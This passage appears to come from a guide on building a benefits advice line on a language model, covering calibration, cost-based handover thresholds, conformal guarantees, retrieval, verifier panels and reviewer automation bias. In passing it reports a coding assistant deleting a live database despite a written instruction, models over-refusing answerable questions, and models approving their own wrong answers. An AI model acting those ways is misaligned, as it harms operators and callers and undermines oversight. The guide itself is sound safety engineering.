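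Access to a model's internals can improve discrimination more than any correction from outside. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and its advantage remained after the team removed answers whose reasoning had already revealed a probability. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's similar advantage was no longer clear after a similar check.

Probing the model's internals also revealed influences missing from its written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecasting model's input. In 460 cases this shifted the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning did not change beyond normal variation, so a deployer reading only that text would have missed the article's influence. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107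 cases. Providers could give deployers this information without releasing the weights by running such probes themselves and returning the figure with each answer.

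## Deciding when the system should answer and when it should hand over

Once staff have corrected the model's confidence figures against graded answers, the advice line can send a draft straight to the caller if the confidence is above a chosen threshold and otherwise pass the question to a caseworker. Researchers call this selective answering. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers the system sends, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers itself.

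Sometimes the service should ask a question or decline instead of handing over to a caseworker. If a caller asks how much she can earn but doesn't name the benefit, the service should ask which one, since a caseworker would have to ask too. If the question is about another agency's payments, the service should decline and name that agency. A confidence threshold may miss both cases, because a model can base its answer on an unstated assumption about the missing fact and still assign that answer very high confidence.

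### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a review by a caseworker costs *R* and a wrong answer costs *E*, including the harm to the caller. If a draft has probability *c* of being right, sending it costs (1 − *c*)*E* on average, while reviewing it costs *R*. Sending is cheaper when (1 − *c*)*E* < *R*, which means

*c* > 1 − *R*/*E*.

With *R* = £4 and *E* = £100, the threshold is 0.96. At that confidence, the expected harm is 4% of £100, or £4, which is the same as the cost of a review.

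The rule works only if the confidence figures are calibrated. If only 90% of the drafts marked "97%" are right, the agency accepts £10 of expected harm on each to save £4. The rule also leaves out reviewers' mistakes, which make a review worth less and so lower the threshold.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive the same rule on a different scale. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and a needless refusal loses *C* points, so answering is the better choice when

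*c* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

Here 1 + *L*, the difference between a right and a wrong answer, corresponds to *E*, and 1 + *C* corresponds to *R*. If refusing carries no penalty, this is also the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

The agency should set *E* separately for each kind of question. The threshold is 0.20 if a wrong office address costs a caller £5, but 0.99 if a wrong statement about eligibility costs her £400. Leaving this judgment to the model seems unwise. When Lei and colleagues told four models to assess the risk of each question before answering, the models' behaviour changed inconsistently.

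The agency should also apply the threshold in its own software, since a model may not follow one given in its instructions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested 20 wordings of an instruction telling one model to decline whenever its confidence was below 100%. Only 13 of them led the model to decline more than 80% of the questions.

### The advice line in three bands

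Suppose the advice line's 10,000 monthly questions fall into three bands of confidence:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong answers | Expected harm per draft sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 98.5% | 105 | £1.50 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 85% | 300 | £15.00 |
| Low | 1,000 | 60.5% | 395 | £39.50 |

A £4 review is worth its cost in the middle and low bands but not in the high one. The totals for each policy are:

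| Policy | Coverage | Wrong answers sent | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 800 | £80,000 | £0 | £80,000 |
| Answer the high and middle bands | 90% | 405 | £40,500 | £4,000 | £44,500 |
| Answer only the high band | 70% | 105 | £10,500 | £12,000 | £22,500 |
| Review everything | 0% | 0 | £0 | £40,000 | £40,000 |

Answering only the high band is the cheapest policy. It also meets the agency's 2% target, because 105 wrong answers are 1.05% of all the answers that reach callers. It might still exceed the limit of nine severe errors a month, so the agency has to check how many of the 105 are severe.

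The saving depends on how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. If every draft had the same figure, 92%, all of them would fall below the threshold and the agency would have to review everything for £40,000. The bands therefore save £17,500 a month. The bands are fairly optimistic, since their AUROC of 0.84 is near the top of the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for published methods.

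If caseworkers have time for only 1,000 of the 3,000 reviews, they should review the low band, and the total cost rises to £44,500. Each further review in the middle band would then prevent £15 of harm on average, so the agency could pay up to £15 per review for extra staff time.

An error target also sets a minimum for the number of questions handed over. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model gets a share *μ* of questions wrong and the target for the answers it sends is *α*, it must withhold at least

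(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of them. For the advice line, that is 0.06/0.98, or about 612 questions a month. Only a perfect confidence measure, which ranked every wrong answer below every right one, could achieve this minimum. The calculation is still useful because it can rule out a model before anyone builds the service. On one set of search-engine questions, five open models were wrong 80.4% of the time on average. Reaching a 10% error rate would mean withholding at least 78.2% of their answers.

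### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use graded answers to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They treat the model as a black box, so they can work with closed models.

The basic method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose callers ask which of six benefits to claim. Staff collect *n* questions with known answers, called the calibration set. They give each question a score for how poorly the model's output fits the correct benefit, such as 1 minus the confidence the model gave it. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

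⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

as the threshold, where *α* is the miss rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, this is the 90th score.

For a new question, the service keeps every benefit that scores no higher than the threshold. The resulting set contains the correct benefit with a probability of at least 90%. The reason is that the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 old ones, and 90 of those positions are within the threshold. If the set contains one benefit, the service can answer. If it contains several, the service can ask a question that distinguishes them or hand over. (Papers call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage" as well, which is a different quantity from the share of questions answered.)

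Conformal risk control extends this idea to other kinds of loss. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), related methods use upper confidence limits to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is what the advice line needs. In Kotte's version, staff start with the strictest threshold and work downward. At each step they take the error rate among the *n* graded answers above the threshold and add a safety margin of

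√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)),

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. They stop when the sum first exceeds the target and use the last threshold that passed.

This margin is large for a strict target. If 10 of 700 graded answers are wrong and *δ* is 0.1, the measured error rate is 1.4%, but adding the margin raises it to about 6%. The agency would need about 60,000 graded answers to certify a 2% target when the true rate is 1.5%. An exact binomial calculation, which is possible because each answer is either right or wrong, would need about 1,500. Kotte tried 716 combinations of open models, datasets and confidence scores. At targets stricter than 20%, the simple margin certified 51 of them and the best alternative certified 80.

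A successful certificate means that, unless staff drew an unlucky calibration set, the average error rate on similar questions is within the target. An individual caller may still have less than a 98% chance of a right answer, because her question may be of a kind the model usually gets wrong. The error rate for a whole group can also be above the target. Suppose the 10% of callers who write in the second language get wrong answers 10% of the time, and everyone else gets them 1% of the time. The average is 1.9%, so the service passes the 2% target. The agency should therefore check each language separately, as with the corrected confidence figures.

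The guarantee also fails if the new questions differ from the calibration set. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such cases, the error rate among the answers sent was also above the target. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not fix this.

Changing the model's settings can do similar damage even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. On a multiple-choice test, sets that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the rate fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. On other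 combinations of models and tests, a mismatch did little harm or made the sets too cautious, so no standard correction is available.

This matters for closed models because a provider may change such settings without telling anyone. The effect could be smaller for confidence figures based on text, since the study used answer probabilities, which temperature alters directly. The agency would still be wise to follow *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which describes choosing a threshold on held-out graded answers without claiming a conformal guarantee. The agency can instead report the error rate it measured, with its interval.

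### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

Sometimes only part of an answer is doubtful, such as the deadline in an answer that also gives an earnings limit and a form. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that removes doubtful claims and keeps the rest. GPT-4 splits its answer into claims, then answers the question five more times. Each claim's score is the number of new answers that contain it. The method deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 combines the rest into a new answer.

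To set the threshold, the two researchers graded every claim in 50 answers from each of three datasets. For each answer, they found the lowest threshold at which no false claim remained, there or at any stricter threshold. They then sorted each dataset's 50 thresholds from lowest to highest and used the conformal formula to choose one, which is the 41st for a target of 80%. A new answer to a similar question then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims.

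On short biographies, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. On search-engine questions, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. The gain on mathematics problems was similar, but the method removed only about 10% of the claims. In one biography of a journalist, it removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept his newspaper career.

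The guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets as well as across questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into halves for calibration and testing, the standard deviation of the result was about nine percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the small test halves, but an agency that calibrates once on a few dozen answers could still fall noticeably below its target.

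In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out a more serious problem. An empty answer counts as factual, so a method can meet its target by deleting everything. They therefore also measured how often any text remained and whether it was enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filtered answers were often of little use.

When they calibrated the method on GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's answers, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought it back to the target but left many more answers empty. More encouragingly for small organisations, small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models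 did, using less than a hundredth of the computing.

Rejoining the claims is another weak point. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that a language model used for this step may reintroduce fabricated claims. Claims can also depend on each other, as the steps of a proof do. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to keep the remaining steps coherent.

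In benefits advice, deleting claims from an answer is risky even when every remaining claim is true. If an answer states an earnings limit and an exception for people with children, and the filter deletes the exception, what remains is true but misleads a parent. Under the agency's definition, an answer is wrong if it omits a step the claim depends on, so the advice line should hand over the whole question when a necessary claim is doubtful. It can safely delete optional background.

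### Whether models decline when they should

A service without usable confidence figures could rely on the model to decide when to decline a question. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or lack a necessary fact. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't give the dog's weight, which the dose depends on.

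Larger models were hardly better at declining unanswerable questions. Training models to reason step by step made them decline 24% less often on average, and the drop occurred even in mathematics and science. These models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Models did better when the system prompt described when to decline. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and the language model that graded the responses agreed with human graders only 88% of the time, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

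The effect of reasoning persists in newer models. Lei and colleagues gave models 7,500 answerable questions and 7,500 that they should decline, and compared four models with reasoning switched off and on:

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% |
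| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% |

The advice line may still do better with reasoning on, because most callers' questions have an answer, while half of these test questions don't. If only 5% were unanswerable, reasoning would raise GPT-5.6 Luna's share of correct responses from about 62% to 76%. But the agency would need another way to catch the unanswerable questions.

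An easy first step is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Without this instruction, four models that Lei and colleagues tested answered more than 70% of the questions, although they should have declined half. With it, all four answered fewer questions and declined more of the unanswerable ones.

Models do better when they have a text to check. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that leading models answered 8.5 to 11.3% of questions whose accompanying passage did not contain the answer, compared with 29 to 51% for open models without special training. This setup is closer to the advice line's. If the document search missed the relevant rule for 500 questions a month, the leading models' rates would still mean about 40 to 60 unsupported answers.

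Developers could probably reduce such errors. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models most for a right answer, less for declining and not at all for an error. Adding a reward for declining could teach a model to decline everything, so they also changed the training objective to keep pushing the models to solve problems. On a hard mathematics test, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

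### The cost of declining too often

A model can get a perfect score on unanswerable questions by declining too often. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. If the advice line handed over 3,600 answerable questions a month, the reviews would cost £14,400, and callers with simple questions would have to wait.

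In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain for the right reason. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of the questions, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A model that knew the answer should abstain only in the second version.

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the right answer was available and on 74.1% when it was not. For ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the rates were 0.2% and 2.1%. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points.

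Astra's abstentions were not necessarily mistakes. The questions were obscure, and a model that can't reliably identify the answer should abstain even if the answer is on the list. When Astra chose an answer, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 26 to 38% for the others. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some of the answer keys may be wrong.

A model's published score can improve because it knows more or because it guesses less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. The same page defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that would be 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the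 lowest rate, at 4%. A deployer who read these rates as the share of all answers that are wrong would misjudge both models.

The best choice of model also depends on what a handover costs. Lei and colleagues found that their ranking of 20 models barely changed when the penalty for refusing was moderate, but changed substantially when the penalty for a needless refusal was 16 times the value of a right answer. As the penalty rose, the advantage shifted from cautious models to those that answered more. The agency can compare models using its own figures by running each candidate on its graded questions and adding £4 for every handover and £100 for every wrong answer.

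## Adding automatic checks and human review

With its confidence threshold in place, the advice line sends 7,000 answers a month straight to callers and passes 3,000 drafts to caseworkers. Of the answers it sends, 105 are wrong, even though the model had high confidence in them. Of the drafts it hands over, 695 are wrong. The agency can catch more of both with safeguards around the model, none of which needs access to its internals. An answer meets them in roughly this order:

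| Safeguard | An error it can stop | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on questions | A confident answer about another agency's payments | A wrong answer to a question within the service's remit |
| Retrieval from approved documents | An answer from memory about a rule newer than the training data | An answer based on a similar rule for another benefit |
| Fixed rules and calculations | Last year's earnings limit | This year's limit for the wrong benefit |
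| Check of claims against sources | A deadline that appears in no document | A claim that matches a repealed rule |
| Second model as checker | An exception that the first model overlooked | A misreading that both models share |
| Content filter | Another caller's address in the answer | A polite false statement |
| Limits on actions | A claim withdrawn by mistake | Bad advice that the caller acts on herself |
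| Human review | An error that the caseworker recognises | An error that the caseworker overlooks or believes |

### Limits on the questions

The simplest safeguard is to screen questions before the model writes anything. The service can ask each caller to pick a benefit from a list and enter the claim date, household details and earnings. Software can then redirect questions about other agencies' payments.

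These limits also turn away some people the service could have helped. If the software wrongly rejects 2% of the advice line's questions, that affects 200 callers a month. The agency should grade a sample of rejected questions as well as a sample of answers, and offer rejected callers a way to reach a caseworker.

### Retrieval from approved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model then answers from those passages instead of from what it learned in training.

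Retrieval helps most when the facts are newer than the training data. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval assistant for dermatology called CORA. On existing exam questions, it raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On questions from case reports published after the models' training ended, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and that of the much weaker Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%. These comparisons exclude more than half of the questions because they cover only those for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient.

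A search that finds the wrong passages can make answers worse. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts judge each stage of a typical system on 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none was. The experts rated 68% of GPT-4o's responses factual without retrieval and 62% with it. GPT-4o's answers became more complete when it retrieved and cited the right evidence, but less complete when the search missed that evidence. In a later test, better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages improved on the typical system for all nine models, but the two strongest still did no better than without retrieval. Medical exam questions rarely depend on a rule that changed last month, so this is a weak argument against retrieval for benefits advice.

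Commercial tools have the same problems. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, counting both incorrect information and false claims that a source supports a statement. In the study's 2024 preprint, the best tool answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's answered 42%. Both companies disputed the findings and have released newer products since the study, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

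A more recent test is closer to the advice line's work. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on questions about US states' unemployment insurance rules. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and LexisNexis's 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval system. Some errors came from searches that missed the relevant provision. Others came from confusing related legal concepts or misreading an exception, which better search alone would not fix.

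Specialised tools can still be better than general ones. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, the clinical tool OpenEvidence had a win rate 24.7 percentage points above its loss rate, while GPT-5.5 had a win rate 21.1 points below its loss rate. OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions from its own users and sent out the surveys, which may have favoured it, but it also came first on questions from an independent benchmark. Because the physicians only stated preferences, the study doesn't show how often any system was wrong.

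The agency can find out where its system fails by recording, for each test question, whether the retrieved passages contained the rule in the answer key. If the rule was missing, staff need to improve the search or the documents. If the passages contained the rule and the answer is still wrong, the model misread it.

### Rules and calculations in ordinary software

A language model can misquote an amount that ordinary software would copy exactly. The agency can keep all current limits, rates and deadlines in a table and have software check every amount and date in a draft against that table. This catches last year's earnings limit even if the model repeats it every time, because the check doesn't rely on a language model.

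Software can also do the calculation. The model extracts the facts from the caller's message, a program applies the rule, and the model puts the result into words. The weak point is the extraction. If a caller earns £600 a month and the model records £600 a week, the program will calculate the wrong result. The service can reduce this risk by asking the caller to confirm the recorded facts before the program runs.

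Fixed rules cover only what staff have written down, so they can't settle whether a caller's unusual living arrangement counts as a shared household. The agency can find the maximum number of errors such software could have prevented by counting the errors in the graded test answers that involve an amount, a date or a simple condition. Someone must also update the table on the day a rule changes, or the check will start to reject right answers and pass wrong ones.

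### Checking each claim against its source

A source check can test, in order of increasing difficulty, whether the cited document exists, whether the quoted passage appears in it, whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the rule is still in force and applies to this caller.

Checking that a cited source exists is not enough. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool. Three citations made the judges suspicious. The cited authorities were real but did not contain the quotations attributed to them. The briefs also misstated what two earlier cases had decided. A text search would have caught the false quotations, but finding the misstated decisions required reading the cases. The lawyer had spent six hours on the first draft and still missed these errors.

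LLRX gives an example from the older Stanford study of a failure at the last step. LexisNexis's tool described a legal rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. The advice line could make the same mistake with a repealed benefit rule, so each document in its collection needs a start date, an end date and a link to whatever replaced it.

Language models can do the reading, but they raise many false alarms. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, which could search for the sources itself, caught 84.4% of the errors. Only about 41% of its flags were correct, a figure implied by its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the two rates. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. At that rate, checking the advice line's 7,000 direct answers would take about 107,000 steps a month. The small claim-checking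 models that Chen and colleagues tested cost far less to run, but they depend on the service having found the right text.

### A second model as checker

A model can check the draft for errors that a comparison with the source would miss, such as an omitted exception. The model that wrote the draft is the easiest one to use, but it tends to approve its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer they had produced themselves, even in a fresh conversation that hid who wrote it.

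Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do clearly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer and not just a different one. A lightweight outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the writing model reviewing its own work.

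A second model is also a poor substitute for an expert at judging which answer is better. Feng and colleagues had three leading models judge the same comparisons as the physicians. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and combining the models' votes did not help.

### How far models make the same mistakes

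A second model is less useful as a check if it gets the same questions wrong as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing both models with more accurate ones could therefore reduce their errors but make the remaining errors more similar.

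*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not show which model it was.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a claim against a source. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

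*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On 5.1% of the questions all nine were wrong, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

The best single judge roughly matched or beat Kohli's whole panel, but a panel can help when its members are similarly good. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family is better than adding another prompt.

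How closely models' errors match also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading checkers overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is lower than the multiple-choice results would suggest, perhaps because multiple-choice questions offer every model the same plausible wrong option. The overlap may still be more than chance, since two checkers that each err independently on 10% of cases would both be wrong in only about 5% of the cases that at least one gets wrong.

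Published correlations can't tell the agency how its own pair of models will behave. It needs to try both on the same wrong answers.

### What each further check adds

Suppose the agency adds a claim check to its 7,000 direct answers. The check catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers. The agency then adds a second model that has the same rates when tested alone.

| Arrangement | Errors left | Right answers held up by the latest check | Share of its flags that are real errors |
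|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 105 | 0 | – |
| Claim check | 21 | 345 | 20% |
| Second model added, misses independent | 4 | 328 | 5% |
| Second model added, catches 30% of what the claim check missed | 15 | 328 | 2% |

The claim check catches 84 errors, but only one flagged answer in five is wrong, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 66 to 1. Having a caseworker review all 429 flagged answers at £4 each would cost about £1,700, well below the £8,400 of harm the errors could cause.

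The second model's value depends on how much its misses overlap with the claim check's. If the misses are independent, the second model catches 17 more errors, which is worth £1,680, and the reviews cost about £1,380. If it catches only 30% of the errors the claim check missed, it finds about six, which is worth £630, and the reviews cost about £1,340. The agency would lose money, and reviewers would see about 50 false alarms for every real error.

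Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains why later checks do worse. Some errors are easy to spot and others fool nearly every check of the same kind. The first check removes the easy ones, so the next one faces a harder set. If both checks miss a share *m* of errors on average, and a share *b* gets past both, the correlation between their misses is

(*b* − *m*²)/(*m*(1 − *m*)).

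In the table's last row, *m* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the correlation is 0.625. Under Han's main distribution of difficulty, a third check of the same kind would catch only about 18% of the remaining errors and leave 12. If all three checks were independent, they would leave fewer than one error.

In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each check misses 30% of errors, and the correlation is 0.3. Assuming independence gives a failure rate of 0.24% after five checks, but the true rate is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. These figures come from a formula and simulated data, so they show how large the mistake from assuming independence can be, not how often it occurs. If every check of a given type misses certain errors, adding more checks of that type won't remove them. Han advises changing the kind of check, for example by using another source of evidence or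 an ordinary software tool. For the advice line, the table of current rates would probably be a better second layer than another language model.

The agency can use the 80 wrong answers from its tuning questions to measure how much the misses of the claim check and a second model overlap. If the claim check misses 16 of them, a second model with independent misses should miss about three of those 16. If the second model misses 11 of the 16, its errors clearly overlap with those of the claim check. The staff should examine the 28 wrong answers in the highest confidence group separately, because these are most like the 105 errors that now reach callers. Errors that got past the confidence threshold may also be harder for other checks to catch.

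### Content filters and limits on actions

A content filter checks for material that an answer should never contain, such as threats, links to unapproved websites or another person's details. It doesn't check whether the answer is true. It can also block legitimate questions and good answers. For example, a caller who describes violence at home may be asking about emergency support, and a crude filter could reject the question or the reply. The provider may also run its own filter, so the agency should test the two together and count what they wrongly block.

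Limits on actions matter once the service does more than write text. The advice line might read a caller's record and prepare a form, but need her approval before it submits or withdraws a claim. Changing bank details might also require a caseworker's approval. The agency should enforce these limits through access permissions, because a written instruction did not stop the coding assistant that deleted a live database.

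*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related safeguard called an assistance gate. The system stops and asks for help if several next steps seem plausible or if it lacks a detail that the action needs. If a caller with two claims writes "cancel my claim," the service should ask which one she means. An approval step works only if people read what they approve, so the confirmation screen should state the consequence, such as the date payments would stop.

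### How uncertainty builds up between the parts

Small failure rates in several parts can add up to a large one for the whole service. Suppose the advice line identifies the right benefit for 98% of questions. It finds the current rule for 97% of those and reads it correctly for 97% of the rest. If every mistake leads to a wrong answer, accuracy is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.92,

or 800 wrong answers a month, even though no part fails more than 3% of the time.

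Multiplying the rates is valid only because each rate covers just the cases where the earlier parts succeeded. Testing the parts separately rarely produces such rates, because staff may test each part on cleaner input than it gets in use.

Xia and colleagues reviewed how confidence figures, search scores and checkers' verdicts pass from one part of a system to the next. They found that much of the trouble comes from misreading what a figure means, even when the figure is accurate. A search might give a repealed rule a relevance score of 0.95, and a checker might give a 97% probability that the rule supports the draft. Both figures may be accurate, but the caller would still get last year's limit because neither measures whether the rule is in force.

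They describe three ways in which a figure can lose its meaning:

- Its interpretation changes when software converts it, as when "three of four samples agree" becomes "75% likely to be right".
- A later part treats it as a statement about something else, as when a score for one passage becomes a score for the whole answer.
- Someone uses it for a decision it can't support, as when a score meant for sorting drafts becomes the rule for sending them without review.

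There is no general formula yet for combining such figures. Xia and colleagues list this as an open problem because the figures differ in kind and their errors may depend on each other. They recommend recording what each figure refers to and what it is for. Without a formula, the agency can still group graded answers by the signals they received, such as "high confidence, rule found, checker approves", and measure how often the answers in each group are right.

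If a caseworker approves a wrong draft and the service saves it for reuse, hundreds of later callers may receive the same mistake with no sign that anyone was unsure about it. Saved answers therefore need an expiry date and stricter checks than answers used only once.

### How often reviewers miss errors

The cost calculation for the three confidence bands assumed that caseworkers catch every error. If they pass 20% of the 695 wrong drafts, 139 errors reach callers. Adding the 105 errors in the direct answers brings the total to 244, or 2.4% of all answers, which is above the service's 2% target.

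If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, it is cheaper to send a draft without review when its confidence is above

1 − *R*/((1 − *m*)*E*).

With *R* = £4, *E* = £100 and *m* = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.95.

People often accept wrong advice from a machine even when they would have got the answer right alone, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. A caseworker may therefore accept a wrong amount or miss an exception that the draft leaves out.

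The effect can be large even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong more often than a good product's would be, so the results may not apply to everyday practice. But like the radiologists, the advice line's caseworkers would see many good drafts before a bad one.

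*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathologists. They dropped a correct first judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so it can't be compared with the 20% of wrong drafts that the caseworkers are assumed to miss.

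In their study of CORA, Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then answer again after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may come from having a second look.

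The published counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, better than the physicians did with its help. In the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the physicians' final answer was right only 31 times, so they missed about two thirds of its errors. Caseworkers with the rules in front of them may do much better, but the agency should demonstrate a 20% miss rate rather than assume it.

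Wrong answers were more persuasive when sources seemed to support them. When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no source supporting CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

Other research also suggests that adding a person does not always improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone.

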